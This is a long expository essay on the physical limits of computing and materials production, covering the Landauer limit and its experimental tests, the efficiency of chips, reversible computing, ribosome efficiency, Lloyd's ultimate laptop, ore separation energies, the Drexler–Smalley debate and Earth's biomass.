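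Refrigerating a computer doesn't lower the minimum total energy needed to erase its memory. Erasing a colder memory takes less energy, but pumping the heat out into warmer surroundings takes at least as much work as the cooling saves. An agent gains only if its surroundings are colder too, which is why some writers expect patient civilisations to wait for the universe to cool.

### Testing the limit

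*Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives a full account of the first test, done in 2012. The memory was a glass bead two micrometres across, suspended in water. A laser beam switching between two points ten thousand times a second created two traps side by side. The bead represented 0 in the left trap and 1 in the right. To erase the bit, the team dimmed the laser to lower the energy barrier between the traps from over 8 kT to about 2 kT. They then moved the container so that the water dragged the bead to the left, and brightened the laser again.

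The team calculated the heat from the bead's path and the force on it, and averaged it over a few hundred runs for each setting. Slower erasures produced less heat, because drag is weaker at lower speeds. The heat extrapolated to 0.72 kT for an infinitely slow erasure, close to the predicted 0.693 kT. The bead sometimes ended up on the wrong side, and the team left those runs out of its average, which is a weakness of the experiment.

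In *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014) tracked a particle with a camera and used electrodes to push it as if it were moving between two traps separated by a barrier of 13 kT. Full erasure took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work. In a control, the team lowered and raised the barrier as before but didn't push the particle towards either side, so the procedure erased nothing, and it took only 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. The particle moved about in both cases, so the comparison ties the work to the loss of information.

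Other groups have tested different kinds of memory. In *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014), Hong and colleagues measured the energy lost when erasing bits stored in tiny magnets and found it consistent with the limit. Magnets are a more practical way to store data than a bead in water.

These tests count only the energy that goes into the memory. Jun and colleagues deliberately left out their camera, computer and lamp. *Information-thermodynamics link revisited* (2019) objects that the early experiments ignored the energy needed to reshape the traps, which is at least several kT. This is a serious engineering point, because a working computer has to power its own controls. But any uncounted energy can only put a real machine further above the limit.

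*Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath* (2026) reports erasing a memory using 78 per cent of the Landauer limit, the minimum energy that erasure requires. The result appears to violate the limit only because the comparison omits a change in the memory's temperature. A delay in the feedback that controlled the memory had cooled it, and the limit is lower for a colder memory. Reversing the sign of the delay warmed the memory and raised the energy used to 120 per cent of the limit.

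### The price of speed

Bérut and colleagues needed tens of seconds to get close to the limit, and a ten-second push dissipated about twice the minimum energy. The excess depends on how long the particle takes to drift between the two states, so smaller memories can be erased faster with the same energy. Reducing friction also helps. *Information and thermodynamics: fast and precise approach to Landauer's bound* (2021) reports that a microscopic vibrating beam came within 1 per cent of the limit in a tenth of a second.

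*Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (Barros, Whitelam and colleagues, 2026) describes using such a beam to erase a bit in about a thousandth of a second, roughly the time of one vibration. At that speed the heat has no time to escape, so the memory warms up during erasure and the minimum work rises from 0.69 kT to about 1 kT. The team used machine learning to find a sequence of forces that cut the work to a quarter of what the simple procedure needed and made failures rare.

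So faster operation uses more energy, and *Reliability and operation cost of underdamped memories during cyclic erasures* (2023) suggests that this could explain why fast devices use so much more than the limit. It can't be the whole explanation for ordinary chips. In *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025), Shimizu, Chida and colleagues tested a silicon cell of the type used in computers' main memory (DRAM), counting single electrons as they moved on and off its capacitor. Even with effectively unlimited time, the cell never reached the limit, and it wasted more energy when it erased more reliably.

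The reason is that a capacitor has only one resting state, whereas a bead between two traps can rest in either one, which lets an experimenter merge the traps gently. A stored 0 or 1 is a charge held away from the capacitor's resting state. As soon as the transistor lets the charge move, it flows toward that state and its energy turns into heat. Shimizu and colleagues expect the same constraint in most modern electronics, since most circuits consist of transistors and capacitors. If they are right, slowing down a conventional chip would not bring it to the limit.

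### What present chips spend

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) collects typical figures for the energy use of modern chips. CMOS is the transistor technology that nearly all processors use. The last column divides each figure by 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

| Event | Joules | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Switching a logic gate | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ | 35,000 to 35 million |
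| One 16-bit arithmetic operation, logic only | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 52 million |
| Sending a bit across the chip | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 210 million |
| Reading or writing a bit in DRAM | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 1.7 billion |
| Sending a bit off the chip | 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ | 350 million to 3.5 billion |

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor introduced in 2022, has 80 billion transistors, runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second and draws 700 watts. If about a tenth of its transistors switch in each cycle, as in a typical chip, it performs 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches a second, or 2.1 × 10¹⁶ per joule. If each switch counts as one erasure, the limit would allow about 17,000 times as many per joule.

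That comparison makes the chip look more efficient than it is, because it counts every switch, useful or not. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, each of which takes some 15,000 switches. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers and keeping a 16-bit answer loses only about 16 bits of information, so the chip uses roughly 15 million times the minimum energy per useful operation. Nvidia's specifications for the next generation, the B200, imply only about 1.6 times as many operations per joule.

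### Where the energy goes

Most of the energy a chip uses goes into charging wires. A circuit sends a 1 by raising a wire to the supply voltage V, and a 0 by draining it. If the wire has capacitance C, each cycle turns CV² of energy into heat, half during charging and half during draining. Wires on a chip have a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre, so sending a pulse along one centimetre of wire at 0.7 volts dissipates about 10⁻¹² joules, or 340 million times the Landauer limit.

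Smaller transistors use less energy, but a centimetre of wire has about the same capacitance however thin it is. Ho and colleagues found that capacitance per centimetre had not improved in the industry's technical roadmaps between 2007 and 2022. Wires already accounted for about half of switching power in 2004, and they think the share has grown since. Wire capacitance is also why fetching a number from memory can take far more energy than doing arithmetic with it.

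Lowering the voltage from 0.7 volts to 0.1 would cut the energy by a factor of 49, since the energy is proportional to the square of the voltage. In theory transistors can still switch at 0.036 volts, but the current through one that is on would then be only about four times the current through one that is off. Ho and colleagues think the error correction needed at that level would use up the savings.

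Chips also need a margin against thermal noise. Random thermal motion can push a bit over an energy barrier of height E with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT) per attempt. At the Landauer limit, where E is kT ln 2, this probability is one half. A chip with the H100's transistor count and speed would have about 1.5 × 10²⁰ such attempts per second. By this simple rule, limiting errors to one a year would require a barrier of about 64 kT, or 92 times the Landauer limit. Present switching energies are far above this, so noise explains only a small part of the gap.

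Ho and colleagues estimated the maximum energy efficiency of conventional chips by adding the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires. They gave each unknown a wide range, such as 30 to 3,000 switches per operation, and drew combinations of values at random. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule for 4-bit numbers, which are precise enough for some machine-learning work. Assuming that the energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits, this is about 200 times the efficiency of the H100.

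The estimate is uncertain by a factor of about five either way, and it depends on guesses about how far engineers can shrink wires and lower voltages. It also assumes that chips will continue to discard the energy stored in each wire.

### Computing without erasing

In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer could carry out any calculation using only steps that lose no information. One suitable building block is the Toffoli gate, which has three input bits and three output bits. It leaves the first two bits unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the first two. Applying the gate a second time restores the original bits.

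Suppose a machine has to work out whether three bits, a, b and c, are all 1. Reversible computing does this in three stages:

1. Compute. One Toffoli gate writes a AND b into a blank working bit. Another combines that bit with c and writes the answer into a second working bit. The machine keeps a, b and c.
2. Copy the answer. The machine flips a third blank bit if the answer is 1. Nothing disappears, because the copy replaces a known 0.
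3. Run backwards. The machine applies the two Toffoli gates again in reverse order, which returns both working bits to 0.

The machine now has the inputs, the answer and clean working memory, and it has erased nothing. Without the last stage, intermediate results would accumulate until the machine had to erase them. It must still erase the answer once it needs the space, but that takes one erasure per bit of the answer, however long the calculation was.

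Reversible computing saves much more energy in a real circuit than the Landauer limit suggests. A reversible circuit raises the voltage on a wire gradually, instead of connecting it abruptly to the power supply, and later draws the charge back out for reuse. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes software that converts ordinary circuit designs into reversible ones, explains that the charge has a path back only if the circuit un-computes the result. A conventional circuit that loses a bit therefore also loses all the switching energy, which is thousands of times the Landauer limit. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) reviews an experiment that gave early evidence that the principle works. In it, moving charge through a resistor without erasing information dissipated much less than kT ln 2.

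The method roughly doubles the number of steps, because the computation must also run backwards, and the circuit needs extra wires and working bits. Recovering the charge also takes time. Halving the speed roughly halves the energy lost per operation, so each chip draws about a quarter of the power, but the owner needs twice as many chips for the same output. Hannah Earley, the chief technology officer of the British start-up Vaire, told FirstPrinciples that this approach does the same work for half the power bill but requires more hardware. Slowing down saves energy only up to a point, because transistors leak a little current all the time and they leak for longer during a slower calculation.

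Vaire has built the most prominent recent test chip, Ice River. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that, in August 2025 tests, the chip used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.41 for a circuit that adds numbers and 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors. A factor of 1.41 corresponds to a saving of 29 per cent, consistent with the Science News figure.

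The chip's circuits are simple, and Earley told eeNews Europe that the team put more effort into the part that recycles energy than into the logic. The industry analyst Jon Peddie still described the company's chips as proof of concept in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* (April 2026).

The predicted gains from reversible computing are far larger than those demonstrated so far. Fanatical Futurist (2025) cites an estimate of up to a 4,000-fold gain from research at Sandia National Laboratories by Michael Frank, who has since worked on Ice River. Vaire says it believes all computation will be reversible in 15 years. Both predictions come from people with a stake in the technology, and no one has yet shown a large gain in a chip that does useful work at a competitive speed.

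### How close living cells come

Cells also process information, and in one task they come close to the minimum energy required. A ribosome makes proteins by reading a genetic message and joining amino acids in a chain, selecting each from 20 kinds. *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells* (Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues, 2017) compares the energy this takes with a generalised form of the Landauer limit. Selecting one specified amino acid from 20 equally common kinds requires at least kT ln 20, or 1.24 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. For each one it adds, the ribosome uses four molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, or 3.17 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which is about 26 times the minimum.

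Copying DNA uses 165 times the minimum energy, calculated by the same method. Kempes and colleagues cite estimates that synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, use 100,000 to 100 million times the minimum, which overlaps with the figures for chips. They give a figure of 5.27 × 10⁻¹³ joules per bit operation for the best supercomputers of the time, or about 180 million times the minimum.

The ribosome uses energy efficiently because it works slowly, on single molecules in one place. A bacterial ribosome adds about 20 amino acids a second, while a transistor can switch in a ten-billionth of a second. The parts a ribosome needs drift to it by random thermal motion, so it has no wires to charge. A synapse uses thousands of molecules and ions because it has to pass a signal between cells within about a millisecond. Nerve cells, like chips, use energy mainly to work fast and to move signals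 reliably over a distance.

A cell also uses energy that isn't counted in the energy for one step. The smallest bacteria use so much energy replacing damaged proteins that they need over ten times as much energy per useful amino acid as the largest bacteria do.

The factor of 26 falls to about 16 if every amino acid is treated as distinguishable from all the others, because that raises the minimum energy. The ATP also supplies the energy for joining the amino acids together, which any method of making a protein would have to do. Kempes and colleagues leave open whether evolution selected for this efficiency, since most chemical processes that do the same job might be about as efficient. Still, the ribosome shows that matter can process information within a factor of a few dozen of the limit at ordinary temperatures, though not that it can do so at the speed of a chip.

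### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

The Landauer limit concerns the energy a computer turns into heat. Seth Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, asked a different question: how fast could a computer run if it could use all the energy it contains? Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a system to change from one distinguishable state to another, and the time is shorter the more energy the system has. A computer with energy E can perform at most

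2E / πħ operations a second,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Dividing the energy among more processors makes each one slower, so the total stays the same.

Lloyd applied this to a one-kilogram "laptop" with a volume of one litre. The energy in its mass, 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. He estimated its memory at about 2 × 10³¹ bits, based on the number of states that a kilogram of matter and energy could be in within a litre.

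These figures follow from constants of nature, and Lloyd offers no plan for a machine that could reach them. To use all its energy, the laptop would have to turn its matter into radiation at nearly 600 million kelvin, which he compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even with fewer than one error in ten billion operations, correcting the errors would require about 4 × 10²⁶ watts to flow through the machine, slightly more than the sun's total output.

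Small quantum computers already flip their bits as fast as the speed limit allows for the energy they apply, but that energy is a minute fraction of the energy in their mass. Lloyd also estimated that a kilogram of ordinary solid matter could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second, with one bit on each of its roughly 10²⁵ atomic nuclei and 10¹⁵ operations per bit per second. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts even at the Landauer limit, or 170 times the power of the sunlight striking the Earth. Such a computer would have to run far more slowly or erase almost nothing. An agent would run into the problem of waste heat long before it ran short of matter to compute with.

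### How much of the gap agents could close

Present computing methods are very far from the limits of physics, but chip-makers know how to close only part of the gap. Even if conventional chips reached the efficiency ceiling that Ho and colleagues estimate, a useful operation would still use about 75,000 times the minimum energy. Efficiency has been doubling about every 2.7 years, and at that rate chips would reach that ceiling about two decades after the H100. Closing most of the remaining gap would take hardware that recovers its energy or works at the scale of molecules, and no one has yet built either kind to run at a useful speed.

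Energy is also not what limits most buyers of computing. In 2023 an H100 chip cost about $30,000, and Ho and colleagues estimate that the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. Most of the expense was in arranging matter into a chip, so a chip that used no energy would have cut the total bill by only 9 per cent.

In the longer run, these limits bear on Deutsch's disagreement with Wright and colleagues over whether knowledge can keep increasing what an agent gets out of a joule. At a given temperature, erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy that knowledge can't reduce. Known physics sets no minimum energy per step for calculation itself, so Deutsch's view could hold there. To take advantage of this, an agent would have to work slowly and keep its errors rare, since correcting each one requires at least one erasure. It would also need more machines to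 get the same results in the same time, so it would be saving energy by using more matter.

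## How far mining and manufacturing are from their physical limits

An agent that builds extra machines to save energy needs material for them, and materials are seldom found pure in nature. Making a pure material takes a minimum amount of energy, because the agent must separate the atoms it wants from the others around them and break the chemical bonds that hold them. For the metals that industry uses most, the best plants use only two or three times this minimum, a far smaller gap than in computing. Extracting a scarce metal from ordinary rock would take thousands of times the minimum.

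### What it costs to separate atoms

The least work needed to take one mole of a substance (6 × 10²³ atoms) out of a large, dilute mixture is about

W = RT ln(1/x),

where x is the fraction of the mixture's atoms that belong to the substance, T is the temperature, and R is the gas constant, 8.31 joules per mole per kelvin. The same formula gives the work of squeezing a gas into a fraction x of its volume at constant temperature, since both jobs gather scattered particles into a smaller space. It also has the same form as the ribosome's minimum of kT ln 20 for picking one amino acid from 20 kinds.

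The minimum energy needed to extract a substance from a mixture grows only logarithmically with dilution. Making the mixture ten times more dilute adds RT ln 10, or 5.7 kilojoules per mole at room temperature, however dilute it already was.

Copper shows what this means in practice. British Geological Survey's *Commodity Profile* (2007) puts the average concentration of copper in the Earth's crust at about 50 parts per million by weight, so a kilogram of copper is spread through 20 tonnes of average rock. (An estimate of 60 parts per million would make it just under 17 tonnes.) A copper atom weighs about three times as much as the average atom in rock, so by number copper makes up only one atom in 60,000. The minimum is then

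W = 8.31 × 298 × ln(60,000) ≈ 27,000 joules per mole.

A kilogram of copper contains 15.7 moles, so an ideal process would need about 0.43 megajoules (MJ) to separate it, enough energy to bring a little over a litre of water to the boil. Assuming a copper concentration of 60 parts per million instead of 50 lowers this figure by less than 2 per cent.

The formula assumes an ideal mixture, in which the copper atoms are scattered at random and have no special attraction to their neighbours. In rock, copper atoms are bonded to oxygen or sulphur, and freeing copper from copper oxide, for example, takes at least another 2 MJ per kilogram. But where the copper sits in tiny grains of its own mineral, it is already partly separated from the rest of the rock, which lowers the minimum. The formula also assumes that the agent takes only a little of the copper from a large mass of rock. Extracting all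 of it would add about 0.04 MJ per kilogram. Even with these corrections, the minimum is no more than a few megajoules per kilogram.

### Why mines spend so much more

A typical copper mine blasts and crushes its ore, then grinds it to powder to free the grains of copper mineral from the waste. It floats those grains off in a froth and sends them to a smelter. Engineers rate the hardness of a rock by its Bond work index, the energy needed to grind a tonne from large lumps until most of it fits through holes a tenth of a millimetre wide. 911Metallurgist's *Table of Bond Work Index by Minerals* gives about 19 kilowatt-hours per tonne for basalt, a common volcanic rock. Grinding 20 tonnes would therefore take 380 kilowatt-hours, or about 1,400 MJ, roughly 3,200 times the ideal separation energy.

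The next table applies the same calculation to ores. It assumes that every rock is as hard as basalt and that the mine recovers all the copper. The middle row uses the British Geological Survey's figure for the lowest grade that is usually worth mining.

| Source | Copper by weight | Rock per kg of copper | Ideal separation | Grinding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich ore | 4% | 25 kg | 0.17 MJ | 1.7 MJ |
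| Poorest ore usually worth mining | 0.4% | 250 kg | 0.26 MJ | 17 MJ |
| Average rock | 0.005% | 20,000 kg | 0.43 MJ | 1,400 MJ |

Moving from the poorest ore to average rock raises the minimum energy needed to separate out a given amount of copper by two-thirds, but it multiplies the energy needed for grinding by 80. The minimum grows with the logarithm of how dilute the copper is, while the grinding energy grows in proportion to the amount of rock milled. In average rock, one atom in 60,000 is copper, and the mill has to break up all the rock around it.

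Ballantyne and Powell (2014), in *Benchmarking comminution energy consumption for the processing of copper and gold ores*, surveyed mines that produced 24 per cent of the world's copper and 15 per cent of its gold. They found that ore grade affected the energy used for crushing and grinding more than ore hardness, the fineness of the powder or the efficiency of the equipment did, so they recommend removing waste rock before grinding. Palacios, Abadias and colleagues (2019) treat ore deposits as a kind of energy saving, measured by the usable energy needed to extract and concentrate the same mineral from bare rock.

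Better mills would close only part of the gap. In *The efficiency of copper ore comminution*, Jacob, Cooper and colleagues (2017) tested a laboratory ball mill, a turning drum in which heavy balls break the rock. They derived a practical minimum energy by squeezing samples of Chilean copper ore until they broke, because the minimum calculated from the new surfaces that grinding creates was too low to be a useful target. The mill was about 3 per cent efficient by the practical standard. If a mill that reached this practical minimum cut the grinding energy for average rock in the same proportion, it would still use about 40 MJ per kilogram of copper, almost a hundred times the ideal separation energy.

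Grinding might not free the metal. According to *Earth resources* (Skinner, 1979), many scarce metals in common rock, including tin, lead and zinc, form no grains of their own. Their atoms are held singly inside the crystals of ordinary silicate minerals, so the agent would have to break down the crystals to extract them. Melting 20 tonnes of rock takes more than 30,000 MJ. Mines now produce about 23 million tonnes of copper a year, and melting enough average rock to contain that much would take more energy than humanity uses in a year. An agent could in principle recover most of this heat as the rock cooled, but no one has built a plant that does so on anything like this scale.

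Engineers get much closer to the minimum energy when the mixture is a liquid. In desalination, a membrane lets water molecules through and holds back salt, and in the best plants this step uses only about twice the minimum. Some copper mines avoid fine grinding by trickling acid through heaps of broken ore, then extracting the copper from the liquid with a chemical that binds to little else. This method handles the copper nearly atom by atom and produces about a sixth of the world's mined copper. It works only where the acid can reach a copper mineral that dissolves easily.

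### What it costs to break bonds

The minimum energy for breaking bonds is the change in a quantity called Gibbs free energy, which chemists have measured for thousands of compounds. To turn iron ore into iron, for example, an agent must remove the oxygen:

2 Fe₂O₃ → 4 Fe + 3 O₂

Removing the oxygen from iron ore takes at least 6.6 MJ per kilogram of iron. Aluminium binds oxygen more strongly, so its minimum is about 29 MJ per kilogram. For most copper ore the minimum is negative, because the ore is a sulphide and oxidising its sulphur to sulphuric acid releases more energy than freeing the copper takes.

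A 2026 study of 123 materials compares these floors with embodied energies, the amounts industry actually uses, taken from a database compiled by the engineer Michael Ashby. Most of the floors are between a few and a few tens of megajoules per kilogram, and eleven are below zero. The table gives examples from the study. The last row is an estimate for a film that keeps moisture out of solar cells.

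| Material | Floor (MJ/kg) | Present processes (MJ/kg) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyethylene | 17.5 | 28 | 1.6 |
| Steel | 6.6 | 13 | 2.0 |
| Aluminium | 29 | 76 | 2.6 |
| Copper from sulphide ore | below 0 | 37 | none |
| Aluminium oxide, as a thin film | 0.02 | 200 | 10,000 |

The most efficient commercial plants use 2.2 times the physical minimum energy to make steel from ore and 2.4 times the minimum to make aluminium, slightly more than the factor of about two given in the comparison. The comparison's engineering source, *World Best Practice Energy Intensity Values for Selected Industrial Sectors* (Worrell, Price and colleagues, 2007), lists the energy use of these plants as 14.8 MJ per kilogram of steel and 70.6 MJ per kilogram of aluminium. The aluminium figure leaves out bauxite mining and the energy content of the carbon electrodes, about 0.4 kilograms of which are consumed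 per kilogram of metal. Counting that carbon as fuel would raise the aluminium ratio to nearly three.

How electricity is counted matters more than either omission. Databases often count the fuel burned to generate it, and Worrell and colleagues assume that two-thirds of that fuel's energy is lost before the electricity reaches the factory. Counted this way, aluminium takes 174 MJ per kilogram, six times the physical minimum. The fuel energy is lost in the power station, so an agent that burns coal would incur this loss, but one with solar panels or dams would avoid it.

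Aluminium smelters show why the remaining gap is hard to close. A smelter passes an electric current through aluminium oxide dissolved in molten salt. In theory this takes 6,360 kilowatt-hours per tonne of aluminium, but the best cells use about 13,000. Much of the extra energy pushes the current through the salt at a useful rate and becomes heat, some of which keeps the salt molten. A smaller current would waste less energy per tonne, but the smelter would need more cells to make the same amount of metal, and the salt would freeze if the current were too small. Reversible circuits involve a similar trade-off between energy and equipment.

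For some materials, even the best known method uses far more energy than the physical minimum. That minimum is about 19 MJ per kilogram for titanium, but producers use several hundred. They first turn the ore into titanium chloride, then remove the chlorine with magnesium, which is itself expensive to make. Engineers have tried for decades to replace this process, without commercial success.

These inefficient cases account for less of total energy use than the efficient ones do. *The Energy Required to Produce Materials* (Gutowski, Sahni and colleagues, 2013) reviews the five materials that take most of the energy: steel, cement, paper, plastics and aluminium. It examines whether industry could double its output by 2050 while halving its energy use, which would require 75 per cent less energy per kilogram. The best available equipment, technologies still in development and far more recycling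 would together reduce the energy per kilogram by only a little over half.

Recycling saves energy because the agent has already broken the bonds that held the metal in its ore. Worrell and colleagues give 2.5 MJ per kilogram for recycled aluminium and 2.6 MJ per kilogram for steel made from scrap, which are 4 per cent and 18 per cent of the energy needed to make each metal from ore. But scrap comes from old products, so a fast-growing economy has too little of it and must get most of its metal from ore.

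### Building with single molecules

If the waste comes from handling matter in bulk, one remedy would be to handle it molecule by molecule. The physicist Richard Feynman suggested in a 1959 talk that nothing in physics forbids arranging atoms one at a time. The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed an industry based on this idea, molecular manufacturing, in which machines would build products by placing reactive molecules at exact positions. His book *Nanosystems* (1992) contains the most detailed case for it.

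The factory Drexler describes would work in stages:

1. Wheels with molecule-shaped pockets in their rims pick the right molecules out of a liquid feedstock and carry them into a vacuum.
2. Conveyors attach the molecules to tiny tools.
3. Each tool presses its molecule against the product at the one spot where a bond should form, then comes away.
4. Larger machines join the resulting blocks into bigger ones, until the product is large enough to hold.

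Heat makes everything at this scale shake, which could make a mechanical arm miss its target. Drexler treated the arm as a spring and calculated how far its tip would move. The typical distance is √(kT/s), where s is the arm's stiffness. For a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre at room temperature, the tip would be displaced by about 0.02 nanometres, an eighth of the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond. An arm that stiff would nearly always reach the right spot.

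Drexler estimated that a one-kilogram system could make a kilogram of diamond-like product in an hour while giving off about 1.1 kilowatts of heat. That is about 4 MJ per kilogram, compared with aluminium's 70.6, but his example starts from acetone, an organic solvent that already contains a great deal of chemical energy. An agent that started from carbon dioxide would need at least 33 MJ per kilogram of diamond, more than the minimum for aluminium. It would first have to break the bonds in the carbon dioxide, and placing atoms precisely does not reduce the energy this takes.

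### The dispute between Drexler and Smalley

The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such machines could not work. In a chemical reaction, he wrote, about five to fifteen atoms around the site move together, so a machine would have to control all of them. That many manipulators would not fit in so small a space, because they are themselves made of atoms. He called this the problem of fat fingers. He also described a problem of sticky fingers, in which a manipulator could not release the atom it was carrying because its own atoms would bond to it.

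Smalley also calculated that a single machine placing a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to make a mole of any substance. Drexler had always planned to use enormous numbers of machines, so this objection doesn't apply to his proposal.

Drexler replied that his design had no such fingers. A tool would hold one reactive molecule and bring it to the right place, where it would react as molecules do when they collide in a liquid. He pointed to the ribosome as proof that a molecular machine can build complex products under instruction.

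In a published exchange with Drexler in 2003, Smalley argued that enzymes and ribosomes need water, and that living things that depend on them cannot make steel, copper or silicon crystals. He said Drexler's machines would have the same limits if they used something like enzymes. Otherwise, Drexler had to explain what would steer the reactions, since pushing two molecules together doesn't guarantee that they will react as intended. Drexler answered that positioning the molecules would steer the reactions, because a molecule held in a vacuum can react only with what the machine puts in front of it.

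Drexler was more convincing about fingers, because Smalley was criticizing a machine that Drexler had not proposed. Smalley's point about steering reactions was stronger. Calculations can suggest that a particular tool will form a particular bond, but a factory would need many tools that work reliably, and in 2003 hardly any of them had been tried.

The US National Academies reached much the same view in *A Matter of Size*, a 2006 review that Congress requested. The committee accepted that theorists could calculate how such systems might perform, but concluded that no one could yet reliably predict their eventual range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency. It recommended funding experiments that could test the theory.

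Laboratories have since done several of the basic steps. In 2003 a team in Osaka used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put another in its place by mechanical force alone. Five years later, researchers there swapped individual atoms at room temperature to write a pattern. In 2016 a group in Delft stored a kilobyte of data by sliding chlorine atoms on cold copper. Chemists in Manchester took an approach closer to the ribosome's in 2013, making a ring-shaped molecule that travels along a molecular thread and joins three amino acids in order, taking about half a day for each link. More recently, researchers at CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, have used purpose-made molecules on a silicon surface to pull hydrogen atoms from a microscope tip, mechanically controlling where the reaction happens.

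These experiments refute the strongest form of Smalley's claim, that machines cannot guide single reactions by position. But they are extremely far from manufacturing. A kilogram of diamond contains 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, and a microscope that placed one every second would need about a hundred million times the age of the universe to make it. Even at a million atoms a second each, it would take 14 thousand trillion machines to produce a kilogram an hour. An agent might get that many by building machines that copy themselves, but by 2026 no laboratory had shown a machine that could do this by placing atoms.

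### Which improvements the evidence supports

Better processing could let an agent make each kilogram of material with less energy, do the same job with less material, or use poorer ores.

The evidence supports only modest savings in energy per kilogram for the most important materials. Even an agent with perfect technology would need a third to a half of the energy that the best steel and aluminium plants use now. Much larger savings are possible in thin films, electronics and metals such as titanium, where little of the energy goes into the chemistry itself. Experiments with single atoms don't show that molecular manufacturing would save energy, since the microscopes they rely on use vastly more energy per atom than a smelter does.

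The case for using less material is stronger, because manufacturers have already done it many times. An aluminium drinks can weighed about 21 grams in the early 1970s and weighs about 13 now. Hair-thin glass fibres have replaced heavy copper telephone cables and carry far more data. If Drexler is right that molecular manufacturing could make parts with a tensile strength of 50 gigapascals, they would be roughly fifty to a hundred times as strong as good steel for their weight. But a part that has to resist bending or buckling would save less weight than one that only has to resist pulling, and the strength estimate assumes nearly perfect crystals.

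The work that compared the 123 materials also includes a design for a minimal solar panel, a plastic film that machines would unroll on the ground. It would weigh about 100 grams per square metre, against some 11 kilograms for an ordinary panel, mainly because it would have to last only one year instead of twenty-five. Per year of service, it would therefore use about a quarter as much material. The design also depends on a type of solar cell that no one yet produces on a large scale. Physics requires the layers that absorb light to be about half a micrometre thick, and the cables to have enough metal to carry the current. But the absorbing layers make up only about 5 per cent of the film's weight, and most of the rest is protection.

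The gap between what physics allows and what industry has achieved is widest in the use of poorer ores. *Ore grade metal production and energy*, a US Geological Survey forecast from the 1970s, concluded that no one would mine copper for ordinary uses from deposits below about 0.20 to 0.25 per cent. The Aitik mine in northern Sweden now works ore at about that grade, helped by the gold and silver in the same rock, but average rock contains only one-fortieth as much copper. To use average rock, an agent would need a low-energy way to take silicate crystals apart and recover the energy, as well as a way to sort the atoms afterwards, which is the only part Drexler's sorting wheels address.

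An agent could avoid part of this problem by choosing common materials. Iron makes up about 5 per cent of the Earth's crust and aluminium about 8 per cent, so neither requires moving thousands of tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal. Aluminium already replaces copper in most overhead power lines because it carries more current for its weight. Where a common element can replace a scarce one, the agent's main excess over the physical limit is the factor of two or three for breaking bonds, rather than the factor of thousands for handling rock.

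## How much of Earth's matter and sunlight living things use

After about four billion years of life on Earth, the dry mass of living things is about one part in 24 million of the mass of the crust. Plants and algae store only about a thousandth of the sunlight the planet absorbs. These figures support the third premise of the argument for abundance, that living things use almost none of the matter available. Yet organisms constantly compete for food, light and space, so the unused matter around them does not mean they have enough. Living things mostly have to use the chemistry they inherited, whereas a factory can often replace a scarce element with a common one.

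### A census of living matter

In *The biomass distribution on Earth*, Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) combined hundreds of studies to estimate the mass of all living things. They counted only carbon so that they could compare a tree with a jellyfish, which is nearly all water. Biologists have sampled most groups in only a few places, so the team estimated the amount of life elsewhere from its relationship in the samples to conditions mapped worldwide, such as temperature or depth. Forests were easier to estimate because countries keep inventories of them and satellites can measure tree height.

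| Group | Carbon (billion tonnes) | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 450 | 1.2-fold |
| Bacteria | 70 | 10-fold |
| Fungi | 12 | 3-fold |
| Archaea (single cells that resemble bacteria) | 7 | 13-fold |
| Protists (amoebas, many algae and similar organisms) | 4 | 4-fold |
| Animals | 2 | 5-fold |
| Total, with viruses | 550 | 1.7-fold |

The dry mass of living things is about twice the mass of their carbon, or about 1.1 trillion tonnes. *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues, 2020) estimates their mass including water at 2.2 trillion tonnes. The crust weighs about 2.6 × 10²² kilograms, so dry living matter is one part in 24 million of the crust and one part in 5.5 billion of the whole Earth. Each square metre of the Earth's surface has, on average, about 2 kilograms of dry living matter and 50,000 tonnes of crust.

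Later work has mainly lowered the figure for microbes deep underground. Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Distribution of biomass on the planet* cites a reassessment that puts bacteria and archaea together at 23 to 31 billion tonnes of carbon, less than half the census figure. Elhacham and colleagues adopted a similar value, which reduces the total to about 500 billion tonnes. *The sizes of life*, which sorts biomass by body size, gives wider margins of error, about a factor of a hundred for organisms up to 10 grams and about ten for larger ones. Even ten times as much life as the census found would be less than one part in two million of the crust.

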